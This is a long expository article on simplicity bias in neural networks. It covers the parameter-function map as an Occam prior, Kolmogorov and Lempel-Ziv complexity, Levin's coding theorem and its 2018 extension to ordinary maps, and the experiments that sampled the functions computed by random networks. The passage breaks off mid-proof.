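# Simplicity bias in neural networks: the parameter-function map as an Occam prior

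## Background: from a network's parameters to the function it computes

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a neural network with randomly chosen parameters to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. Since 2018, researchers have proposed it as an answer to the long-standing question of why deep networks with many more parameters than training examples still make good predictions on new data. The explanation is a form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. How far the explanation holds depends on what "simple" means and how much more often simple functions occur, both of which have exact definitions.

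### Parameters, training and generalization

A neural network is a formula that turns a list of input numbers into an output. It consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products and a further number called its bias, and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The architecture, meaning the number of layers, their widths and the nonlinear function, stays fixed while the parameters vary.

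Random initialization sets the parameters before training, usually by drawing them from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. Training then adjusts the parameters to fit a set of examples, each an input with its correct label. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, calculates which small change in the parameters would most reduce the error on that batch, and makes that change. The aim is generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs outside the training set. A function that fits every training example is called an interpolator, and training large networks routinely produces one.

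In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed studying generalization through the parameter-function map, their name for the rule that takes each parameter setting θ to the input-output function f_θ that the network computes. The map is many-to-one because different parameter settings can compute the same function. Swapping two units of a hidden layer, along with their weights, gives one such setting. So does doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights.

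Nothing guarantees that every function gets an equal share of the parameter settings. The share of a function f is its prior probability,

P(f) = ∫ 1[f_θ = f] p(θ) dθ,

where p(θ) is the distribution from which the parameters come and the bracket equals 1 when the network computes f and 0 otherwise. In plain terms, P(f) is the long-run fraction of random draws that yield f. The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means a probability assigned before any data arrive. The idea that a random network defines such a prior is older than the debate about simplicity: *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) traces it to earlier work on Bayesian neural networks.

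### Seven-bit functions and a learner without preferences

P(f) is easiest to study when the functions are few enough to count. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and a single output, also read as 0 or 1. It has 2,001 parameters, including biases. There are 2^7 = 128 possible inputs, and listing the outputs for all of them in numerical order, from 0000000 to 1111111, gives a 128-bit string that fully describes the function. There are therefore 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38, and Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their network can express almost all of them.

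Now suppose a learner sees the correct outputs for 64 of the inputs and must predict the other 64. The training data fix half of the string, so 2^64 functions (about 2 × 10^19) fit the data perfectly. If the learner picks one of these functions uniformly at random, its chance of being right on any unseen input is exactly one half, whatever the target. This is because the functions can be paired so that the two in each pair differ only on that input, where one is right and the other wrong. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, used this unbiased learner as a baseline for the same reason.

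More data would not help a learner that picks uniformly at random among the functions that fit the data. Even with 127 of the 128 outputs known, it would have only a 50 percent chance of getting the last one right. Very few of the functions that fit also predict the unseen inputs well. Their number of errors on the 64 unseen inputs follows a binomial distribution with mean 32 and standard deviation 4, so only about five in a trillion get at least 58 of the 64 right. If a trained network does better than chance here, it must be more likely to arrive at some of these functions than others, which is all "preference" means in this subject. The preference also has to suit the target, because every learner scores 50 percent on unseen inputs when averaged over all 2^128 targets.

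### The random-label experiment

This difficulty would be limited to toy problems if practical networks, despite their many parameters, could reach only a modest set of sensible functions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this possibility in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, replaced every training label with a random one, and trained standard image networks on it without changing the training settings.

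A small Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters, trained without regularization (methods that discourage overfitting), reached 100 percent accuracy on the random training labels but 9.78 percent on the test set, no better than guessing among ten classes. The same network trained on the true labels, also without regularization, reached 100 percent in training and 85.75 percent on the test set. Training on random labels took longer only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20 percent of the random labels without being tuned for the task.

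Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, then gives each point its own hidden unit, with a threshold just below that point. A unit outputs zero for every point below its threshold, so one can solve for each output weight in turn, from the lowest point up. There are 128 seven-bit inputs, so a network with 263 weights can compute any of the 2^128 Boolean functions on them.

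These results undercut the usual explanation of generalization. Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training and test error by the capacity of the whole class of functions a model can express. One standard measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is defined by how well the class can fit random labels. The experiment comes close to measuring this quantity and puts it near its maximum of 1, where the bound guarantees nothing. The two runs also used the same architecture, training method and images, and differed only in their labels, so no quantity that ignores the labels can account for the difference between 85.75 and 9.78 percent.

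Regularization did not explain why the networks generalized well either, since they did so without it. Random cropping of the images and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, together raised the Inception network's test accuracy on true labels only from 85.75 to 89.05 percent. However, AlexNet, another image network, failed to fit random labels when weight decay was on.

None of this contradicts the classical theorems. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that those theorems guarantee generalization when the class of functions is simple, but don't rule out that a rich class might generalize well without that guarantee. Still, the size of the class no longer explains why networks generalize. A great many functions fit the training data exactly but differ on unseen inputs, and it remains to be explained why training tends to find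 one that generalizes.

The preference for functions that generalize could come from the training method. Zhang and colleagues showed that for linear models, SGD started from zero finds the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm among those that fit the training data exactly. They were cautious about how much this explains, because on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step raised that norm from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error. Two years later, Valle Pérez and colleagues proposed that the preference comes mainly from the parameter-function map. If most of the parameter settings that fit the data produce functions that generalize, then almost any method of finding a fit will tend to find such a function.

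### Measuring simplicity

On this view, functions with high P(f) should be simple, so we need a measure of simplicity. The most fundamental candidate is Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the function's 128-bit string on a fixed universal computer. Switching to a different universal computer changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on the string. No algorithm can compute K, because finding the shortest program would require knowing which programs ever halt. *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026) explains that K can only be approached from above, since any program that prints the string gives an upper limit.

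*Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the constant can be large enough to matter for short strings, and 128 bits is short. It therefore makes little sense to assign an exact number of bits to K for a constant function. Counting gives a firmer result for random strings. There are fewer than 2^118 programs shorter than 118 bits, so at least 99.9 percent of the 2^128 strings have no program that short.

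Experiments usually use Lempel-Ziv complexity as a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each the shortest piece that has not occurred before. Repetitive strings produce fewer, longer phrases than patternless ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues average the number of phrases from forward and backward readings, then multiply by log2 of the string's length, which is 7 for 128 bits. They give a constant 128-bit string a score of 7.

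The function that copies the first input bit has the string of 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which splits into three phrases in either direction and scores 21. The function that copies the last bit has the string 0101… and also scores 21. Copying any of the five bits in between gives four phrases and a score of 28, although the seven functions differ only in which bit they copy. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The score depends on the order in which one lists the inputs, which is not part of the function.

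Class balance is a much cruder measure because it depends only on the proportion of ones among the outputs. It is usually expressed as entropy, which is 0 when all outputs are the same and 1 when they split evenly. The string 0101… has the same class balance as a random string with 64 ones.

Other measures capture smoothness, meaning how little the output changes when the input changes slightly. For a Boolean function, the smallest input change is flipping one bit. Sensitivity is the number of the seven possible flips that change the output, averaged over all 128 inputs. A constant function has sensitivity 0, and a function that copies one input bit has sensitivity 1. For a random function, each flip has an even chance of changing the output, so the average is about 3.5.

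Fourier degree describes the same property algebraically. If +1 stands for 0 and −1 for 1, every Boolean function has a unique expansion as a weighted sum of products of input bits, such as x1, x2x5 or x1x3x4. Each product is a parity, equal to +1 when an even number of its bits are −1 and to −1 otherwise. The degree is the number of bits in the longest product with a nonzero weight. Sensitivity is the average length of the products when each counts in proportion to its squared weight. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) calls this the "average degree" of the expansion. The degree itself is less informative because about 93 percent of all functions have degree 7. The product of all seven bits has zero weight only if the function agrees with it on exactly 64 of the 128 inputs.

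### The case of parity

Seven-bit parity is one of the 2^128 functions. It outputs 1 when the input has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A one-line program can compute it by counting the ones and taking the remainder on division by two. Yet flipping any bit of any input changes the output, so its sensitivity is 7, the maximum, which only parity and its negation reach.

Its string is the first 128 terms of the Thue-Morse sequence, which begins 0110100110010110. Jahannia and Stipulanti (2024), in *Exploring the Crochemore and Ziv-Lempel factorizations of some automatic sequences*, proved exactly where the phrases of that sequence begin and end. The 128-bit string has 13 phrases, which gives it a score of 91. A random string of the same length typically has between 20 and 23 phrases.

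| Function | Shortest program | Lempel-Ziv score | Entropy | Sensitivity | Fourier degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | very short | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of one input bit | very short | 21 or 28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Parity of all seven bits | very short | 91 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Typical random string | close to 128 bits | about 140 to 160 | close to 1 | about 3.5 | usually 7 |

Parity can be computed by a one-line program, yet its Lempel-Ziv score is roughly midway between those of a copied bit and a random string. This mismatch is largely due to the small size of the example. By Jahannia and Stipulanti's result, each additional input bit adds only two phrases, so ten-bit parity scores 190, while a random string of the same length, 1,024 bits, scores above 1,000. At seven bits, the size used in most of the counting experiments, the Lempel-Ziv score is a poor estimate of parity's Kolmogorov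 complexity.

A function can also be smooth without having a short program. For example, a function that outputs 0 everywhere except at 12 randomly chosen inputs has a sensitivity of at most 1.3, far below that of a random function. But there are about 2^54 such functions, and by the same counting argument as before, most of them have no program much shorter than 54 bits.

Constant functions and functions that copy one input bit are smooth and also have short programs, so they can't show which of the two properties random networks favour. Parity has a short program but is not smooth, so it can. If random networks favour functions with short programs, parity should appear far more often than a typical function, but if they favour smooth functions, it should be among the rarest. Parity is still used as a test. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) examines the biases of multilayer perceptrons and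 transformers on noisy versions of it.

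## Short descriptions and probable outputs: the coding theorem, 1964 to 2018

When a universal computer runs random bits as its program, a theorem shows that it is more likely to produce outputs that have short programs. For example, the string of parity's outputs on many input bits comes up far more often than a typical string of the same length. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because they are not universal computers. But in 2018, three researchers derived a weaker version that applies to many ordinary maps, and the claim that networks have a simplicity bias grew out of it.

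### Random programs

The mathematician Ray Solomonoff wanted a general method for predicting how a sequence continues. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* recounts a discussion in which John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, suggested that if a machine has produced the first part of a sequence, its further output is a reasonable guess at the rest. But many programs print the same beginning and then continue differently, so the method needs a way to weight them.

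Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, proposed weights that depend on the programs' lengths. Suppose coin flips supply the program, bit by bit. A given program of l bits then comes up with probability 2^−l, and the probability that the machine prints x is the sum over all programs p that print it:

P(x) = Σ 2^−l(p).

No valid program may be the beginning of a longer one, so that the probabilities add up to no more than 1. Such programs are called prefix-free.

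*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* illustrates the idea with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey typing at random on M keys produces any particular text of 1,000 characters with probability 1/M^1000. But if a computer runs what the monkey types, the 21 characters of `print "01" 500 times;` produce the 1,000 digits 0101…, so the probability of getting those digits is at least 1/M^21. With 50 keys, this lower bound is about 10^−36, compared with a probability of about 10^−1699 for typing the digits directly.

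Solomonoff's paper contained few rigorous results. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, with putting the framework on a precise footing in 1970 and 1971. In 1974 Levin proved what is now called the coding theorem:

2^−K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x)+c),

where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and c depends on the machine but not on x.

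The left-hand inequality is immediate, because the shortest program alone contributes 2^−K(x) to the sum. The right-hand one is surprising, because it implies that any string made probable by many long programs must also have a short one. Suppose 2^20 different programs of 120 bits each print a certain string. Together they contribute 2^−100, as much as a single program of 100 bits. By the theorem, a program of roughly 100 bits that prints the string must then exist. This holds because one can give every probable output a short code word, which a program of fixed length can decode. The 2018 derivation uses the same method.

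### The additive constant

Switching to another universal computer changes K by at most a constant, a result called the invariance theorem. If U and V are universal computers, U can run an interpreter for V. Any program for V then works on U with the interpreter placed in front of it, so K on U exceeds K on V by at most the interpreter's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped.

The constant matters even more for P, where it becomes a multiplicative factor. With a 50-bit interpreter, the two machines' probabilities for the same string can differ by a factor of 2^50, about 10^15. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that a suitable choice of universal computer can give Solomonoff's prior any shape on strings of a given finite length. The theory therefore makes no prediction about 128-bit strings until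 someone chooses a machine.

Even when the machine is fixed, nobody can compute the prior, for the same reason that nobody can compute K. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, regard this as the prior's main drawback. To use the idea with neural networks, researchers had to find a substitute for K.

### Describing networks in few bits, 1993 to 1997

The first substitutes measured the description length of a network's weights. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp argued that a network generalizes well if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training set. They imagined a sender who knows the training inputs and outputs, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights, then the corrections that turn its predictions into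 the correct outputs. The best network makes the whole message shortest. This is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen had developed for statistics.

The cost of a weight depends on how precisely the sender must state it. Hinton and van Camp therefore replaced each weight by a Gaussian distribution Q and let training adjust both its mean and its width. If sender and receiver have agreed beforehand on a distribution P for the weights, the cost of a weight is

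∫ Q(w) log [Q(w)/P(w)] dw.

This is zero when Q equals P and grows as Q becomes narrower or moves away from P. To justify the formula, they had the sender use a string of random bits to pick an exact value from Q. Sending the exact value takes many bits. But once the receiver has the correct outputs, he can rerun the training, recover Q and work out which random bits the sender used. Since he has received those bits too, they are subtracted from the number needed to send the value.

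They tested the method on predicting how effective peptide molecules are, using a network with 521 weights and only 105 training examples. Without a penalty on information, the network's squared error on 420 test molecules was 0.967 times the error from always guessing the mean. With the penalty, the ratio was 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 from ordinary weight decay.

However, a different network had the shortest total description. All its weights except the output bias were equal and negative, and it predicted no better than guessing the mean. Hinton and van Camp avoided this solution only by starting with a weak penalty and raising it gradually. They called its shorter description a "serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of encoding weights. The encoding could be at fault, since a poor code can assign a long description to a simple object.

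*Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) connected description length with volume. A flat minimum is a large connected region of weight space in which the training error stays low and almost constant. One can describe a point in such a region by halving the range allowed for a weight, recording which half contains the weight, and repeating until the remaining interval lies inside the region. Each halving adds one bit to the description. Larger regions need fewer halvings, so flat minima have short descriptions.

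Their training method searched for low error and a large surrounding box at the same time. In one experiment, the network classified points so noisy that even the best possible classifier would get 9.27 percent of them wrong. Over ten pairs of runs from the same starting weights, ordinary training ended with an error rate 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, while the search for flat minima ended at most 0.25 points above it.

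However, a box around one weight setting is a property of the weights rather than the function. Rescaling a ReLU network's parameters can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one without changing the function, an objection from 2017 that Valle Pérez and colleagues cite. P(f) avoids this problem because it adds up all the parameter settings that compute f. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had already moved some way towards this view, since their theoretical justification used a prior over input-output functions rather than weights.

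In the same year, Schmidhuber's *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) described a search for short programs that write a network's weights. Piepenbrock and Brugman reproduced its experiments in *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020). In one, a single linear unit with 100 weights had to count the ones among 100 binary inputs after seeing only three training examples. Countless weight settings fit three examples, but only setting all 100 weights to 1 gives the right count for every input. Gradient descent has trouble finding this solution because it corrects a weight only if that weight's input is 1 in some training example.

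The search used a simple computer with 13 instructions. Following a scheme due to Levin, it tried programs in order of length and gave shorter ones more running time. It found the four-number program 1, 0, 2, 0. The first two numbers are an instruction to copy the content of address 0 into the next weight. Address 0 holds the program's own first number, 1. The last two numbers send the machine back to the start, so the program writes 1 into every weight. The resulting network counts correctly on all inputs.

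In all of this work, the designers built in the preference for simplicity, either by adding a penalty to the training objective or by trying short programs first, whereas ordinary training does neither.

### A coding theorem for ordinary maps

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, asked whether something like the coding theorem holds for maps that are not universal computers. Their map g takes each of N_I possible inputs to one of N_O possible outputs, and P(x) is now the fraction of inputs that give x. The inputs could be RNA sequences and the outputs folded molecules, or the inputs a network's parameter settings and the outputs functions.

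The derivation begins with a program that applies g to every input of size n and counts how often each output occurs. Running it could take longer than the age of the universe, but Kolmogorov complexity depends only on a program's length. If g and n are given, the program is short, and its length does not depend on x.

The standard Shannon-Fano-Elias construction then turns the tally into a code. It gives each output x a code word of about 1 − log2 P(x) bits, and no code word is the beginning of another. For example, if 256 of a map's 1,024 inputs produce the same output, that output has probability 1/4 and gets a 3-bit code word, while an output that only one input produces has probability 2^−10 and gets an 11-bit code word.

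The tallying program and the code word together are enough to print x. Writing K(x|g,n) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when g and n are given, we have

K(x|g,n) ≤ −log2 P(x) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on x. Rearranged, this is

P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|g,n) + O(1)).

To remove the map from the formula, one includes its description in the program. This costs at most K(g) + K(n) further bits, which gives

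P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + K(g) + K(n) + O(1)).

If the map is simple, meaning that K(g) + K(n) is small compared with K(x) for typical outputs, the upper bound on P(x) depends almost entirely on the complexity of x. If the map needs a longer description than its outputs do, the exponent can be positive, in which case the bound is greater than 1 and doesn't constrain P(x).

Up to this point the argument is a proof, apart from the unknown constants. The last step is an assumption, and Dingle and colleagues call it an ansatz. They replace K(x) with a computable estimate K̃(x), usually the Lempel-Ziv score, and let two adjustable numbers absorb the constants and the errors of the estimate:

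P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b).

(They write the last term as −b. The sign here follows Valle Pérez and colleagues.)

The number a sets how fast the ceiling falls as complexity rises. Dingle and colleagues expect the ceiling to come down to about 1/N_O, the average probability of an output, at the highest complexity. With b = 0 this means that

a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃(x),

so one can predict a from the number of outputs and the score of the most complex one, without measuring any probabilities. The number b moves the whole ceiling up or down. Its default value is 0. Alternatively, one takes a modest sample, finds the most common complexity value, and sets b so that the ceiling passes through the most probable output with that value.

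Dingle and colleagues require the map to be nonlinear as well as simple, with a large number of outputs and many more inputs than outputs. The map must also not produce many outputs, such as the digits of π, that look random to a compression algorithm but have short programs.

The requirement that the map be simple matters in practice. One test used a map that multiplies a string of 32 bits by a fixed 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and records the sign of each result. The map was strongly biased, since more than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1 percent of the outputs, but the probable outputs were no simpler than the others. This map is not simple, because its matrix has 1,024 independent entries, far more information than a 32-bit output contains. When the rows of the matrix were instead shifted copies of a single row, simplicity bias appeared, but only if that row was simple.

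The matrix map resembles one layer of a neural network, but its weights were fixed as part of the map. In the parameter-function map, the weights are the input and the map consists only of the architecture, which takes a few lines to describe. The matrix result therefore need not count against simplicity bias in networks.

### The folding of RNA

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotides, and it folds when some of them bond with others further along the chain. The pattern of bonds is its secondary structure. Dingle and colleagues studied chains of 55 nucleotides. There are 4^55 such chains, or about 10^33, and they fold into roughly 10^13 structures. The folding rules come from physical chemistry and are the same for chains of any length, so the map from sequence to structure is simple in the required sense.

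They generated 20,000 random sequences and computed the most stable structure of each with the Vienna package, a standard program. They wrote each structure as a string of 110 bits, two for each nucleotide, and calculated its Lempel-Ziv score. They used a separate sampling method to estimate how many sequences fold into each structure, because there were too many possible structures for counting repeats to give usable probabilities.

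The slope, a = 0.32, was predicted from earlier estimates of the number of structures and the scores of random strings. Only the offset, −3.2 in the sign convention used here, was fitted to the data. With these values, each additional phrase in the Lempel-Ziv parsing lowers the upper bound on probability by a factor of about 4.5. The estimated probabilities followed the line closely over many orders of magnitude, and the line was still reasonable with the offset set to zero.

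This is good evidence for the slope, which nobody had fitted to the probabilities. It is weaker evidence about simple structures in general, because random sequences mostly lead to common structures, and 20,000 sequences reach only a tiny fraction of the 10^13 structures. Dingle and colleagues note that they probably missed many simple but rare ones. They also found the bias much less clear in chains of around ten nucleotides, where the constants and the crudeness of the complexity score matter more. They found a similar ceiling in other examples, including a model of the circadian clock, a financial trading model and a set of rules for drawing plants.

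### What the bound leaves open

Levin's theorem bounds a string's probability from above and below, so every simple string is probable on a universal computer. The 2018 result gives only an upper bound, so probable outputs must be simple, but some simple outputs may be rare.

Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, describe two RNA structures, each 15 nucleotides long, that have the same complexity score, although one is about 560 times as probable as the other. The rarer structure contains several isolated bonds, which are hard to form for physical reasons. Dingle and colleagues also studied a finite state transducer, a machine with a small fixed memory that reads one string and writes another. It rarely writes a row of zeros followed by an equally long row of ones. A short program can print that string,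 but it has to count the zeros, and for long strings counting takes more memory than the transducer has.

Parity could be in the same position. It has a short program, so the bound in terms of K allows it to be common among random networks, but the bound also allows it to be very rare. We therefore cannot use the bound to determine whether networks favour short programs or smooth functions.

However, outputs far below the bound have little combined probability. Suppose the inputs are strings of 100 bits and some output has a 20-bit description, but only 2^30 inputs produce it. Its probability is 2^−70, which is 50 bits below the bound of 2^−20. We can describe any of these inputs in 50 bits by giving the output (20 bits) and the input's position in the list of those that produce it (30 bits). Very few 100-bit strings have such short descriptions. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis conclude that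 all outputs at least Δ bits below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), again up to an unknown constant factor. Random inputs therefore usually produce outputs near the bound, even if most possible outputs lie far below it.

Estimating K with Lempel-Ziv complexity introduces a different kind of error. Seven-bit parity has a high Lempel-Ziv score, so if some map produced it very often, its probability could exceed the upper bound calculated from that score without violating the bound for K.

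The derivation also needs a finite list of inputs. Theory usually treats a network's parameters as real numbers, but a computer stores each one in a fixed number of bits, so the list is finite. According to Valle Pérez and colleagues, the inputs need not be equally likely if their distribution has a simple description, as a Gaussian does.

Finally, a map can satisfy the bound without being biased. A map that takes 20 bits and returns the first ten gives each of its 1,024 outputs probability 2^−10, and since no ten-bit string needs much more than ten bits to describe, none of them breaks the bound. Dingle and colleagues exclude linear maps like this one, but their conditions don't guarantee that the remaining maps are biased. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) notes that the bound does not force a map to be biased and only constrains the form of any bias it has. *Multiclass classification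 utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) adds that there is still no full account of which systems show simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues argued that the parameter-function map meets the conditions, but they had to sample random networks and count how often each function appeared to find out whether the map is biased and how strongly.

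## What randomly initialized networks compute: the experiments of 2018 and 2019

To find out whether the parameter-function map is biased, Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled parameters at random and counted how often each function appeared. They used the seven-input network with two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and identified each function by its 128-bit string. They sampled up to 10^10 parameter settings and got similar results with uniform and Gaussian distributions.

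If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in 10^10 draws would be about 10^−19. In the experiment, some functions came up repeatedly, so the map is strongly biased.

### The rank law

Ranked from the most frequent to the least, the functions follow a simple rule. The function of rank r has a probability of about

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128).

This is a form of Zipf's law, best known for describing word frequencies. The logarithm is needed to make the probabilities add up to 1, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N is close to ln N. Here N = 2^128 and ln N is 88.7, so the top-ranked function has a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1 percent. The function of rank 1,000 has a probability of about 0.001 percent.

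The rule is meant to describe the trend over many ranks, and it cannot be exact for the most probable functions. Reversing the signs of the output unit's weights and bias swaps the 0s and 1s in the function's string. The reversed parameters are as likely as the originals, so functions come in equally probable pairs, whereas the rule makes the function at rank 1 twice as probable as the one at rank 2.

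Valle Pérez and colleagues extended the trend to the last of the 2^128 functions. In this trend, probability is inversely proportional to rank, so the last function would be 2^128 times less probable than the first, a range of almost 39 orders of magnitude. But 10^10 draws are too few to measure probabilities much below 10^−10, so the experiment covered about eight of those orders of magnitude. By the formula, around 10^8 functions have a probability above 10^−10, or about one in every 3 × 10^30.

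The match between the formula and the measured points is only weak evidence that the law holds over the rest of the range. If the law held only up to rank 10^30 and all later functions had negligible probability, the constant 88.7 would become 69. That would raise the line by 28 percent, which is hard to see on a plot covering eight orders of magnitude.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, tested the extrapolation on a perceptron with seven inputs and a bias term, which can compute a known number of functions, about 8.4 billion. A perceptron is a network without hidden layers, with a single unit that outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted a power law to the rank plot from 10^8 draws, with an exponent of −0.85 rather than −1, and calculated where it must end for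 the probabilities to add up to 1. This gave 7.6 billion functions, 91 percent of the true number. The estimate is close, but it required extending the line by only three or four orders of magnitude in rank, compared with about 30 for the larger network. For a perceptron with five inputs, which has few enough functions to find them all, the probabilities departed from the power law at the highest ranks.

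Under the law, each tenfold range of ranks contains about 2.6 percent of the total probability. The 10^8 or so functions with probabilities above 10^−10 would therefore account for only about a fifth of all draws. The other four-fifths would produce functions so rare that most of them would appear only once, even in a sample of 10^10.

### Probability and complexity

Valle Pérez and colleagues next plotted the probability of each function against its Lempel-Ziv score, using 10^8 draws. They left out functions that appeared only once, because such a function gets an estimated probability of 10^−8 even if its true probability is far smaller. They could see this distortion when they compared samples of 10^6, 10^7 and 10^8 draws.

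Among the remaining functions, the highest probability at each score fell roughly exponentially as the score rose, and no function was both frequent and complex. This is the pattern to expect from Dingle and colleagues' upper bound if the map is biased at all.

The slope fits the theory less well. An early version of the paper fitted the ceiling with a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0, so each additional phrase in the Lempel-Ziv parsing lowers the ceiling by a factor of about six. The rule that predicted the slope for RNA gives about 128/160, or 0.8. With a slope of 0.38, the ceiling is still around 10^−18 at the highest scores. Nearly all functions score close to the maximum, and their average probability cannot be much above 3 × 10^−39. The fitted ceiling is therefore useful for describing the frequent functions but barely constrains the rest.

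The result did not depend on Lempel-Ziv complexity in particular. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the analysis with four other measures:

- The entropy of the string, which depends only on class balance.
- Boolean expression complexity, which is the number of operations in the function after an algorithm has simplified it into a sum of products, such as "x1 and x2, or x3 and not x5".
- Generalization complexity, which adds the fraction of one-bit flips that change the output to the fraction of two-bit flips that do. The one-bit part is sensitivity divided by the number of inputs.
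- The critical sample ratio, which is the fraction of inputs where flipping at least one bit changes the output.

All of these measures correlated with one another on the sampled functions, and the probability plots looked similar. Valle Pérez and colleagues took this as a sign that the bias is robust.

Agreement among these measures does not show that the frequent functions are the ones with short programs. Parity has a short program, but it does not score as simple on any of the five measures. Its entropy and critical sample ratio are both 1, the maximum. As a sum of products, it needs 64 products of all seven bits, more than any other function except its negation. Every one-bit flip changes its output and no two-bit flip does, so its generalization complexity is 1 + 0 = 1, the same as the 1/2 + 1/2 of a typical random function. Its Lempel-Ziv score is also fairly high.

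The critical sample ratio is an especially crude measure of complexity for Boolean functions. A function that copies one input bit has a ratio of 1, the same as parity, because flipping that bit always changes the output.

### Labelling photographs

The critical sample ratio is better suited to images, for which other researchers had introduced it in 2017. It is the fraction of images for which the network gives a different label to some other input within a fixed small distance. The ratio is high when the boundaries between the network's classes run close to many of the images.

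Valle Pérez and colleagues looked for the same bias in a convolutional network, the standard type for images. The network assigned one of two labels to each of 1,000 photographs from CIFAR10. A function in this experiment is a labelling of all 1,000 images. There are 2^1000 possible labellings, about 10^301, which is too many to estimate their probabilities by counting repeats. Instead, the researchers drew 250 parameter settings, recorded the labelling that each produced, and estimated its probability mathematically.

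The estimate uses a Gaussian process approximation. Before conversion into labels, the outputs of a very wide random network on a fixed set of images approximately follow a joint Gaussian distribution, whose covariances can be calculated from the architecture. The probability of a labelling is then the probability that all 1,000 Gaussian variables have the right signs, which also has to be approximated. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared such estimates with direct counts only for a different network and ten MNIST images, which have just 1,024 possible labellings.

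The more probable labellings tended to have lower critical sample ratios. This extends the finding to a realistic architecture and real images, but the ratio measures smoothness. It is low when small changes to an image rarely change its label. The experiment does not show whether the probable labellings also have short programs. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, the preprint of their 2025 article, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) noted that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet compared complexity measures on popular image datasets.

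The early version of the 2018 paper also compared a deep convolutional network with a shallow one, drawing 1,000 parameter settings for each. The deep network produced labellings with a low critical sample ratio much more often than the shallow one, which produced complex labellings more often than simple ones. Valle Pérez and colleagues pointed out that this is compatible with a simplicity bias, because there are exponentially more complex labellings than simple ones. Complex labellings can therefore be more common overall even when a single simple labelling is far more probable than any single complex one.

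The same distinction applies to the Boolean network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues used a network with tanh units, which pass sums through a smooth S-shaped curve, but its prior was nearly identical to that of a ReLU network. They grouped the functions from 10^8 draws by Lempel-Ziv score and found that the total probability was spread almost evenly over the scores. A random draw is thus about as likely to give a complex function as a simple one, whereas a function chosen uniformly from all 2^128 is almost certain to be complex.

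### Class balance in a perceptron

These experiments show a strong bias, but neither they nor the coding-theorem argument explains where it comes from. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues proved that a bias exists in the simplest case, a perceptron without a bias term, which outputs 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero.

Suppose that reversing the sign of any weight leaves the distribution of weights unchanged, as with a Gaussian centred on zero. Let T be the number of the 2^n possible inputs for which the output is 1. By the theorem, T takes each of the values 0, 1, …, 2^n − 1 with probability exactly 2^−n. T cannot be 2^n because the all-zero input always gives a sum of zero, so its output is 0.

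The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and their signs afterwards. There are 2^n sign patterns, all equally likely, so it is enough to show that each pattern gives a different T. With two inputs and weights of sizes 1 and 2, for example:

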